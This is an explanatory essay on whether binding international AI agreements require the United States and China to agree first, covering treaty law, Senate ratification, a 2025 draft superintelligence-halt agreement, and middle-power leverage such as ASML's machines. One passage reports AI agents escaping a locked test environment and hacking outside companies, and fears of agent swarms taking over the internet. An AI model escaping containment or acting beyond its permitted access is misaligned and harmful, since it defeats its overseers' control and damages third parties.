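# Do international AI agreements need the great powers first?

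## What the question is, and the terms needed to discuss it

Governments have discussed international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons for more than a decade, and more recently rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In both fields, a few states hold most of the technology. Researchers therefore disagree about whether other states can make a worthwhile binding agreement on AI without them, or whether the largest of them, above all the United States and China, have to agree first.

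The events of November 2026 can support either answer. On 19 November, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, their third meeting that year. Their earlier meetings had produced, among other things, a longer trade truce and an agreement to improve communication on AI risks (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). None of the meetings produced an AI treaty. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a UN conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without human control. More than 100 states had pushed for a new law, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

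The Geneva conference let any single state block the majority, so its failure may owe as much to that rule as to the power of the states that used it. One lesson to draw from the failure is that nothing happens without the great powers, but meetings between those powers had not produced a treaty either, so waiting for them may not be a good plan.

### Join, lead, or not block

"An AI agreement needs the great powers" can mean three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others. A great power here is a state whose refusal can defeat an agreement on the issue in question.

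The claim that the great powers must *join* means that an agreement will not work if any of them stays outside, however many other countries sign. The usual reason given is free riding, where the outsider benefits from everyone else's restraint without accepting limits itself. Some dangers are also weakest-link problems, in which the outcome depends on the least careful participant. If one badly controlled AI system could do damage worldwide, restraint by a hundred countries that were never going to build such a system changes very little. A great power that joined ten years late would still meet this requirement, because it doesn't concern timing.

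The claim that the great powers must *lead* means that they have to settle the main terms among themselves, or at least sponsor the project, before others can usefully take part. This is much more demanding than the claim that they must join, since it makes any agreement depend on relations between rivals. One can hold that the United States and China must join in the end and still deny that they must lead. For example, middle powers might write the text and wait for those two to join. Middle powers are states such as Brazil that have real diplomatic, economic or industrial weight but cannot match the two leading AI powers alone.

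The weakest claim is that the great powers must *not block* an agreement. Other states can then go ahead, perhaps without the great powers as parties, as long as those powers do not stop them. Under a consensus rule, any one state can stop a decision. The Geneva talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so Panama formally has the same veto as Russia. The majority can escape this kind of veto by moving to a forum with a different voting rule. A great power can also block an agreement by pressuring smaller states, or by staying out when the agreement makes no sense without it, in which case "must not block" means the same as "must join". Changing forums does not solve either problem.

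Any two states could make a binding AI agreement without the great powers, because every state can conclude treaties under Article 6 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 34, however, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The dispute is about what an agreement could achieve while some of the states that matter most remain free to ignore it.

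### How states make a treaty

A large treaty normally passes through six steps, and a reluctant state has different powers at each.

1. *Agenda.* States must agree to take the matter up in some forum. Even this can go wrong. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts how Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday of the Geneva conference and threw the week into disarray.

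2. *Negotiating mandate.* A formal decision tells diplomats to negotiate a text, and of what kind. The wording matters a great deal. Most states in Geneva backed a mandate to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028. By the end of the last night the verb was "elaborate" and the protocol had become an "instrument" with no settled legal status. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the Associated Press account in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) agrees that the states did not commit to binding rules.

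3. *Text.* Diplomats draft the treaty and then adopt it, which fixes its form and content. The default in Article 9 of the United Nations convention is that all the states taking part must consent. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

4. *Signature.* For most large treaties a signature does not yet bind the state. It signals that the state is willing to continue, and under Article 18 the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party.

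5. *Ratification.* This is the act by which the state consents to be bound. The gap between signing and ratifying exists for a practical reason, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains: governments need time to win approval at home and to pass the laws that give the treaty domestic effect.

6. *Entry into force.* At this moment the treaty starts to bind its parties. Most multilateral treaties set a number of ratifications. Some add that particular states, or a category of states, must be among them. Either condition is a minimum participation clause, under which nothing binds anyone until enough states, or the right ones, have joined. If the text is silent and the negotiators have not agreed otherwise, every negotiating state has to consent first.

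Whether a great power can block a treaty therefore depends largely on choices the negotiators make. In a forum that works by consensus, it can block the agenda, the mandate or the text. At a conference that decides by a two-thirds majority, it cannot block any of these alone. In either case, it can prevent the treaty from entering into force only if the drafters make its ratification a condition in a participation clause. They may have good reason to do so despite that risk, because few governments want to accept limits that do not bind their largest competitor.

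### Binding agreements and political commitments

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, while a political commitment is a declaration or pledge by governments that does not. The difference depends on whether the parties meant to bind themselves, not on the document's title. The United Nations guide illustrates this with the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong, which is a treaty, and the 1992 Rio Declaration, which only set out aspirations. A spoken promise between foreign ministers can also be binding if they meant it to be.

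A government has less freedom to back out of an agreement that is legally binding. It must perform the treaty in good faith (Article 26) and may not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (Article 27). If it commits a material breach of a two-party treaty, the other side may suspend or end the treaty (Article 60). It can still leave where the treaty allows, but it must usually follow a set procedure and often give notice. A government that drops a political commitment breaks no law, although it may damage its reputation.

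A recent example of a political commitment is the declaration that Xi, Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. It does not mention AI. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

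Earlier understandings on military AI were of the same kind. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes a US-led political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 55 nations endorsed, and the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement would be binding only if both men had intended it to be, and a minister's summary on television is weak evidence that they did.

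In September 2026 the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When the Trump administration writes "super intelligence", or SI, it means all AI, regardless of capability.

### The vote in the US Senate

Under American law, the president can negotiate and sign an AI treaty but can ratify it only after the Senate consents by a two-thirds majority. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block the treaty. The Senate can also attach conditions, which the president must accept or give up ratification.

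Most American commitments are never put to that vote. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) describes the alternatives. The president can conclude an executive agreement, which binds the United States under international law without the Senate's consent to a treaty. Both houses of Congress approve some of these agreements through the normal legislative process. The president can also sign a non-binding instrument, which creates no legal duty but may still carry "significant moral and political incentives for compliance". American lawyers use the word "treaty" only for agreements that go through the Senate, whereas in international law it also covers executive agreements. A headline saying that the United States has signed "no treaty" can therefore mislead readers about whether the country has made a binding commitment.

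These other routes are attractive because winning two thirds of the Senate nearly always takes votes from both parties, and few contested questions attract that many. The other routes can also be faster. According to the United Nations guide, governments sometimes choose one of the quicker forms, the exchange of notes, to avoid legislative approval. A two-thirds vote became harder for Trump to win in November 2026, when the Republicans lost control of Congress.

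The United States may still be able to bind itself on AI without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An executive agreement might be enough for exchanging information about accidents, for example. The president can also avoid the two-thirds vote for an agreement that limits what private companies may build, but that agreement would probably need an act of Congress before American courts could enforce it.

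### Which states count as great powers

Few countries count as great powers in frontier AI. Camp and Bachman, writing for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, call the United States and China "the two leading AI superpowers". The Associated Press account in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) supports this description. It reports that American companies are advancing the frontier with cutting-edge chips and a fast-growing number of data centres. They lead in compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and keep the design of most of their best models secret. Chinese companies have made major advances even though US-led restrictions bar them from the most advanced chips. Their strategy is to spread cheaper, open-source models around the world, and American firms have adopted some of these models.

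Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns. The Netherlands therefore has some say over who gets the hardware, even though it doesn't make leading models itself. Once a company releases an open model, people in any country with enough computing power can run and adapt it, so many more states can use advanced AI than can build it. An agreement on training the next generation of systems might need only two governments at its core, while one on how people use existing systems would need far more.

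For military AI, the list is longer and harder to complete. The Associated Press counts both Russia and the United States among the top developers of AI weapons. Russia's economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, and Russia would hardly matter to an agreement on frontier models, but it is one of the three biggest nuclear powers and is fighting a war in Ukraine. A country also doesn't need a frontier model to build a drone that picks its own targets. The United States and China could therefore settle much of the rules for frontier AI between themselves, while a weapons treaty still depended on Russia.

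### Three views

Some people think the United States and China must agree first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to this view when he writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". By "global pacing" he means slowing AI development worldwide, though he also wants Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips. He claims only that China must join, and it would take a further argument to show that the two governments must lead.

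Others think that willing states can start without the great powers. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons before the Geneva conference. They did not wait for a great power to act first, but they chose a forum in which a great power could block them. Løvold concludes from the result that states serious about the matter must now use another forum.

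The remaining view is that a binding agreement is premature or even unwise, and that talks are enough for now. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the September meeting that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". Sacks thought Trump and Xi needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries, and did not need a formal agreement to do so.

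Evidence can at least partly settle the disagreements between these views. If the danger is a weakest-link problem, an agreement that leaves out one of the leading developers achieves little, and the case for starting without them depends on drawing them in later. Past treaties offer evidence on whether that happens, whether rivals have made deals that others then joined, and whether summits have led to negotiations or replaced them. The case for talks alone depends partly on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. If the United States and China could not check each other's data centres or weapons, a binding text might give them little that a political commitment does not.

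## The view that the United States and China must agree first

One argument for starting with the United States and China is that most frontier AI development happens there. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call the two countries "essential stakeholders" in any deal to halt that development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California, and have written a full draft of such a deal. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

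Neither the United States nor China is likely to slow AI development alone. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a state that slows down on its own risks falling behind its rivals. Almost any lasting restraint therefore requires each side to be sure that the other is also holding back. On 13 September 2026, Trump played down calls to slow AI development, said that the United States was ahead of China and added that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Associated Press, in ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

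Some supporters of a deal think the rivalry is a reason to make one. Goldstein and Salib wrote in Lawfare in March 2025 that in contests over military technology, "the closer the game, the more sense it makes to declare a ...". If both countries obtain transformative AI at about the same time, the balance of power between them remains. This argument is less persuasive to a government that believes it is comfortably ahead, as Trump's remark suggests his does.

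It is also unclear whether fear of China keeps American companies racing. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks the companies put the most pressure on each other. If so, Washington could relieve much of it with a domestic law that slowed all of them equally. But the Berkeley group estimates that such a law would use up the American lead in about half a year. The companies would then face real pressure from abroad.

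Finally, Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition including both countries "would likely be able to attract nearly all other states", because of their political influence and their position in AI. This turns the claim that the two must join into a claim that they must lead, which has weaker support. The prediction that Washington and Beijing will lead because they are powerful is plausible, but it doesn't show that a text written by others could never persuade both to join.

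### The 2025 draft agreement

The draft, from November 2025, is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. This definition is much narrower than the White House's "super intelligence". They fear such a system would escape human control and cause human extinction, and they think even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt, which could last for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have, among other things, spent several years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Meanwhile, people could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

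An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. It could later admit other states with significant power or with specific leverage over AI development. The limits on training would probably need repeated adjustment, so few parties would have a say in changing the agreement, to let it adapt quickly.

The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations the chips perform. It measures groups of chips in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

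| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the draft would have banned both. Neither was at the very front of the field even in 2025. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 that year, so a small company could afford a cluster at the limit.

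The limit on clusters is much of what makes it hard to train a banned system outside the monitored facilities. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach the level at which a training run needs approval, and about two years to reach the level of the ban. A developer outside the monitored facilities could therefore break the approval rule quite easily, but would need a long time, or many small clusters working together, to train something the draft bans outright.

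A limit on computing power would not work for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less computing power. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it unavoidable here.

Each country would check the other independently. Their intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips using supply-chain records, whistleblowers and data on electricity use. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips they monitor. They would also interview researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited work. The proposal requires finding the chips that companies have already bought, as well as tracking new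 ones, because otherwise each government would assume the other was hiding some.

Other countries that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country outside the coalition pursued superintelligence, the coalition could respond with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Barnett, who also helped write the draft, is more explicit and lists the threat of force among the ways to manage a small number of states that refuse to comply.

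Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government wanted such an agreement in 2025. They propose reaching it in stages, starting with measures that build confidence and make each side's activities more visible. They also list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their plan. An American president would have to defend that loss to the 67 senators needed to approve a treaty, or find a way to join the agreement without them.

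Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a simpler two-country deal, in which the United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Its premise is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, depends heavily on adding huge amounts of computing capacity. A cap on new data centres would be much easier to draft and probably easier to check, but it would not limit existing data centres or improvements in algorithms.

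### Keeping restraint possible

Barnett asks for much less in *The Closing Window* (August 2026). He wants the major governments to keep the ability to restrain frontier AI in case they come to see the risks as unacceptable. He has in mind the regime in the 2025 draft, but governments would not have to adopt it now, and he thinks the preparations would cost relatively little.

He describes how governments could lose this ability without deciding to give it up. Chips might spread so widely, through ordinary sales or smuggling, that nobody could find enough of them again. Training methods might improve until small clusters were enough to build a dangerous model. A company might also train such a model before any limits existed. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The files for the best open models total about one terabyte, which fits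 on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model might therefore never be able to prove to its rivals that no copy survived.

Barnett also rates how easily governments could reverse each development. He considers algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments that now refuse international inspections could still change their minds. If he is right, a failed round of diplomacy does less lasting damage than a few years of uncontrolled technical progress, and it makes sense to begin the practical work before the United States and China have agreed on anything.

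Some of that work doesn't need a US–China agreement. Because so few factories and suppliers produce high-end AI chips, the countries that host them could start tracking new chips among themselves. But finding and monitoring chips already installed in China would require Beijing's cooperation.

Barnett acknowledges that preparation carries its own risk. Governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it takes effect, and may keep them in military data centres that no foreign inspector would be allowed to enter.

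### What the companies' employees asked for

Slowing down together has strong support inside the AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes the company's statement that well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped.

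Employees of several companies followed on 28 July with a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). By the end of that day 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously (copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*).

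The request is closer to *The Closing Window* than to the 2025 draft. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development but did not ask them to do it yet, and the request did not name China or any other partner. The Institute for Progress, a policy research group, found the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies, though it agreed that some preparation was warranted. That vagueness probably helped the statement collect signatures. The statement is good evidence that many people who build AI systems feel unable to slow down alone, but weak evidence about what kind of treaty they would support.

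### Amodei's plan and Beijing's reply

Six weeks later Amodei went further and called for a slower pace now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. AI had begun speeding up its own development around that summer, and OpenAI had disclosed a serious incident in July, in which its AI agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He thought even a year or two more for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

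Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in this order, but he clearly does not think everything has to wait until China agrees.

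The essay was controversial in China because of its position on chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei urged the US government to keep China from getting advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the two governments' new hotline for reporting AI incidents and rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

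Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, responded to the essay on 14 September by telling reporters that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its global governance. The state-run *Global Times* was harsher and dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reports. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States seeks technological hegemony. The Associated Press, however, links the ministry's comments to a separate dispute over American accusations that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models. Guo's statement is therefore better evidence of the government's view of the essay, and he did not rule out cooperation.

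The researchers the *Global Times* consulted made a more substantive complaint. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, noted that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, speaking to the Associated Press, posed the question Beijing was bound to ask: if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

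Amodei's two aims do not strictly contradict each other, because rivals can cooperate on some dangers while competing elsewhere. A hotline for accidents, for example, would weaken neither side's position. A limit on the pace of development is harder to agree on, because it would tend to preserve whatever gap existed when it began. If the United States were ahead then and kept its chip controls, China would in effect be agreeing to stay behind.

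Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, starts from the same problem and argues that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to use the threat of throttling China's AI development to win a deal that restrains both sides. Controls work as a bargaining tool only if China gets something for agreeing, so a promise to keep them whatever happens gives Beijing no reason to make concessions.

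Here the 2025 draft is more consistent than Amodei's plan. Scher and colleagues would accept the loss of the American lead, and they aim export controls mainly at countries outside the agreement, so China could escape the controls by joining. However, they ask the United States to give up what both Trump and Amodei most want to keep. Chinese distrust gets more attention in Washington as an obstacle to a US–China deal, but American reluctance to accept parity may be just as hard to overcome.

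### Whether two countries may decide for the rest

Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China would begin by setting limits on AI for about 190 other countries, though neither has any general right to decide what Brazil or India may build. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a similar complaint about Amodei's essay, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

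Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that the arrangement reflects where power already lies. They add that the council can grow, and that a small one can react faster. They also argue that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. This is a good reason for a worldwide limit, but it doesn't settle who should set it, since everyone in danger has some claim to be heard.

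The complaint also has practical weight. The council could not bind countries that stayed out, so it would have to rely on pressure, and sanctions are harder to justify against a government that never promised anything than against one that broke its word. The council would also need other countries to cooperate. The Netherlands, for example, makes machines that chipmakers depend on, and its government may not want to enforce rules it had no part in writing. China has reason to be careful too, because Xi has called for a global framework for AI governance with the countries of the Global South, and a two-seat council would fit poorly with that.

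Adding seats to the council would partly address this, though it would slow decisions somewhat. A rule that gave other members a vote on sanctions or on changes to the limits would also help. A supporter of the two-country approach can accept all these reasons to design the council differently, because they do not show that an agreement could work if either Washington or Beijing stayed out.

### Countries that build it later

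The more damaging objection is that the United States and China might give up superintelligence only for someone else to build it. Scher and colleagues accept this risk, writing that without worldwide enforcement the next closest developer would probably catch up with the frontier within a couple of years. So even on their account, a deal between the two countries would be only a first step.

They answer that latecomers would need chips and skilled people, both of which are scarce. Few factories make advanced chips, so the coalition could cut off supplies to a country that refused to join. It would also notice if leading researchers disappeared into a secret programme. Barnett agrees that a few states outside the system might be manageable, but he is less hopeful if those states already hold large numbers of untracked chips, or if researchers move to countries that refuse to monitor them.

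Better algorithms would weaken this answer year by year. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² after about four years, and developers could train it without approval under the draft's original limits. At the sixtyfold rate, this would happen in little more than a year. The council could lower its limits, but then it would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips in more places.

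A deal that froze AI development in the United States and China while research continued elsewhere might therefore last only a few years. The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, and they would have to cover every country with capable researchers, including those without a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues admit that they cannot predict how well enforcement would work. They also foresee that leaders might one day suspect a secret project and have to weigh that danger against that of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

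## The view that other countries can start without them

A deal between Washington and Beijing would soon need the countries that make chipmaking equipment, host data centres and train researchers. Some politicians and researchers think these countries should start work on the rules without waiting for such a deal, but they disagree about who should write them. The coalition view is that a group of willing middle powers should draft the rules, pool its members' bargaining power and let the largest states join later. The universal view is that all states must write the rules together, because an agreement between two countries would serve the interests of those two.

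The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, made the general case for coalitions at Davos in January 2026. "When we negotiate bilaterally with a hegemon, we negotiate from weakness," he said, in a passage quoted by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. He thought that countries acting alone end up competing to be the most accommodating. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, builds on the speech and wants middle powers to write multilateral agreements on new global threats. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) applies the idea to AI. It finds that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and recommends that Britain help them.

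Supporters of a coalition and supporters of universal negotiations both deny that the United States and China must lead. Coalition supporters often cite the Mine Ban Treaty, which other countries wrote without waiting for them. Supporters of universal negotiations would include both powers from the start, which also gives them more chances to block an agreement.

### Rules from every state

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argued for the universal view in Shanghai in July 2026. He said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" and that every nation should have a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Like the objection to a two-country council, this argument is about legitimacy. The American and Chinese governments have little reason to protect anyone else's interests. They might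 agree on limits that keep all other countries permanently behind, or share warnings about dangerous systems only with each other.

A club of middle powers is open to much the same complaint. If Canada, Britain and the Netherlands wrote the rules, most of the world's poor would still have no say in them. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* argues that the legitimacy of any such coalition depends on whether it can support the most vulnerable economies.

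Under the legitimacy argument, every country is entitled to be heard but not to veto the result, so a universal conference could decide by majority vote and still satisfy Guterres. But even a perfectly legitimate treaty might have almost no effect on frontier AI if the United States and China ignored it. Supporters still have to explain why those two countries would accept a treaty whose text they did not control.

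China endorses the universal principle while taking a leading role. At the same event, Xi presented the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding members, as China's answer to the Global South's call. In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (2026), Qi and Yin of the state-run *Global Times* contrast China's "openness" with American pressure on other countries to choose a side.

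China can consistently host a forum that is open to everyone, since somebody has to convene it, but universalism also suits its interests. The United States could easily be outvoted in a body where each state has one vote, and if it refused to take part, it would look like the obstacle. China has also continued to discuss AI risks with the United States in bilateral talks. Letting other countries vote on limits for Chinese developers would be a harder test of China's universalism, which it can avoid while the forum deals only with cooperation.

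### What middle powers could bargain with

Middle powers have several possible sources of leverage over the two leading AI powers. Most involve withholding something, which usually hurts the country that withholds it.

| Source of leverage | Main holders | Cost of using it | How the US or China could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands, Japan | Lost exports and investment | US: tariffs, controls on American parts. China: its own machines, limits on rare earth exports |
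| Memory and chip fabrication | South Korea, Taiwan | Damage to a vital export industry and to ties with Washington | US: more factories at home, pressure through security ties. China: its own factories, military pressure on Taiwan |
| Data centre sites | Gulf states and others with land, power or capital | Lost investment, possibly lost access to AI | Both: build elsewhere. US: refuse export licences for chips |
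| Market access | European Union, India, Japan | Local firms lose useful AI systems | US: tariffs. China: trade retaliation. Companies: withdraw products |
| Talent | India, Canada, Britain and others that train researchers | High salaries, or unpopular limits on emigration | Both: better pay and easier visas |
| Votes | Nearly all states | Little, unless a great power retaliates | Both: vote no, ignore the result or press small states one by one |

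Votes are the easiest of these to use and the easiest to ignore. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI and nuclear risks, which is not binding. JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) credits the resolution with bringing worries about accidental escalation into a formal diplomatic forum. The Netherlands and South Korea have also led a series of summits on responsible military AI, but the principles these produce are voluntary. Votes and summits can put a subject on the agenda and supply a text, but they cannot make a nuclear-armed state change its weapons.

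Chip fabrication offers much more leverage, but using it is also more dangerous. American AI companies could not expand for long without Taiwanese chips and South Korean memory, but both governments rely on the United States for their defence. They also find it hard to act together. Taiwan News describes a collective action problem among three advanced Asian democracies, each keeping its AI rules light in the hope of becoming the third major player. The "Chip 4" group, which the United States proposed in 2022 to bring Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together on chip supply, never became a substantial institution.

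A threat to cut off supplies can also destroy the dependence it relies on, because it gives the threatened country a reason to build its own supply. Building new leverage takes years. Vietnam, for instance, hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% over a decade, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge.

Forethought, a research group, suggests that a country could host secure data centres for a frontier company in return for guaranteed access to its models. Having facilities and customers abroad would strengthen the company's position against its own government. But hosting can also strengthen the country that middle powers want to restrain. Chatham House notes that investments by the United Arab Emirates help the United States reinforce its global dominance.

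The main test of market access is the European Union's AI Act. The hope was that companies would follow European rules everywhere because building a separate product for Europe is too much trouble, a pattern known as the "Brussels effect". In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that this hope is fading. The EU has delayed enforcement several times, and a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the US administration for help. Leicht accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an effective tool, but doubts that the EU will enforce it once it becomes a real burden on American companies.

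Talent is probably the weakest lever. Researchers can leave, and a democracy can't easily stop them. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that the United States and China already have a large share of the world's top AI researchers.

Middle powers could also be useful to both rivals. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) looks at South Korea, Singapore and India as possible certifiers and mediators when great powers cannot credibly check each other's AI capabilities or promises. Middle powers would give up much less in this role than in an embargo. Their mediation could help the United States and China keep a deal they already wanted, but it gives neither much reason to make one.

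### The Dutch machines

Chipmaking equipment shows how hard leverage can be to use. Suppose the Dutch government threatened to stop exports of ASML's most advanced machines until the United States accepted a limit on training runs. Stopping exports would not affect existing models or the chips already in American data centres. Chip factories could keep using the machines they had, at least until these needed parts or servicing. The halt would mainly slow the growth of the chip supply over the following years.

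This would affect Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers before American AI companies, because the chipmakers buy the machines. The Netherlands would therefore need the support of their governments, or it would begin by hurting the countries it most wanted in its coalition. It would also risk the sales of ASML, its most valuable listed company. ASML makes its light sources in California, so the US government could cut off a part that the machines can't work without.

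The Netherlands has less left to threaten China with, because ASML already faces restrictions on selling its advanced machines there. ASML can still sell China many older immersion deep ultraviolet machines, but Washington now wants to stop that trade too. In April 2026 a bipartisan group of US senators introduced the MATCH Act, which also covers servicing. It would force allies to tighten their controls on exports to China or face unilateral American restrictions on their equipment.

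The Dutch government has opposed the bill while cooperating with Washington. In June its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed up to Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, the same week the Dutch were lobbying against the bill (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). In late November he told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU (Reuters, relayed by Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026).

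Other European leaders backed the Dutch. EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič voiced serious concerns on 30 November (People's Daily, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). Two days later Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and French President Emmanuel Macron said Europe must show solidarity when a member faces economic pressure (Chen, *US bid to extend China tech curbs*, 2026). Chinese state media have an interest in emphasizing a quarrel between Western allies, but the leaders' statements are public.

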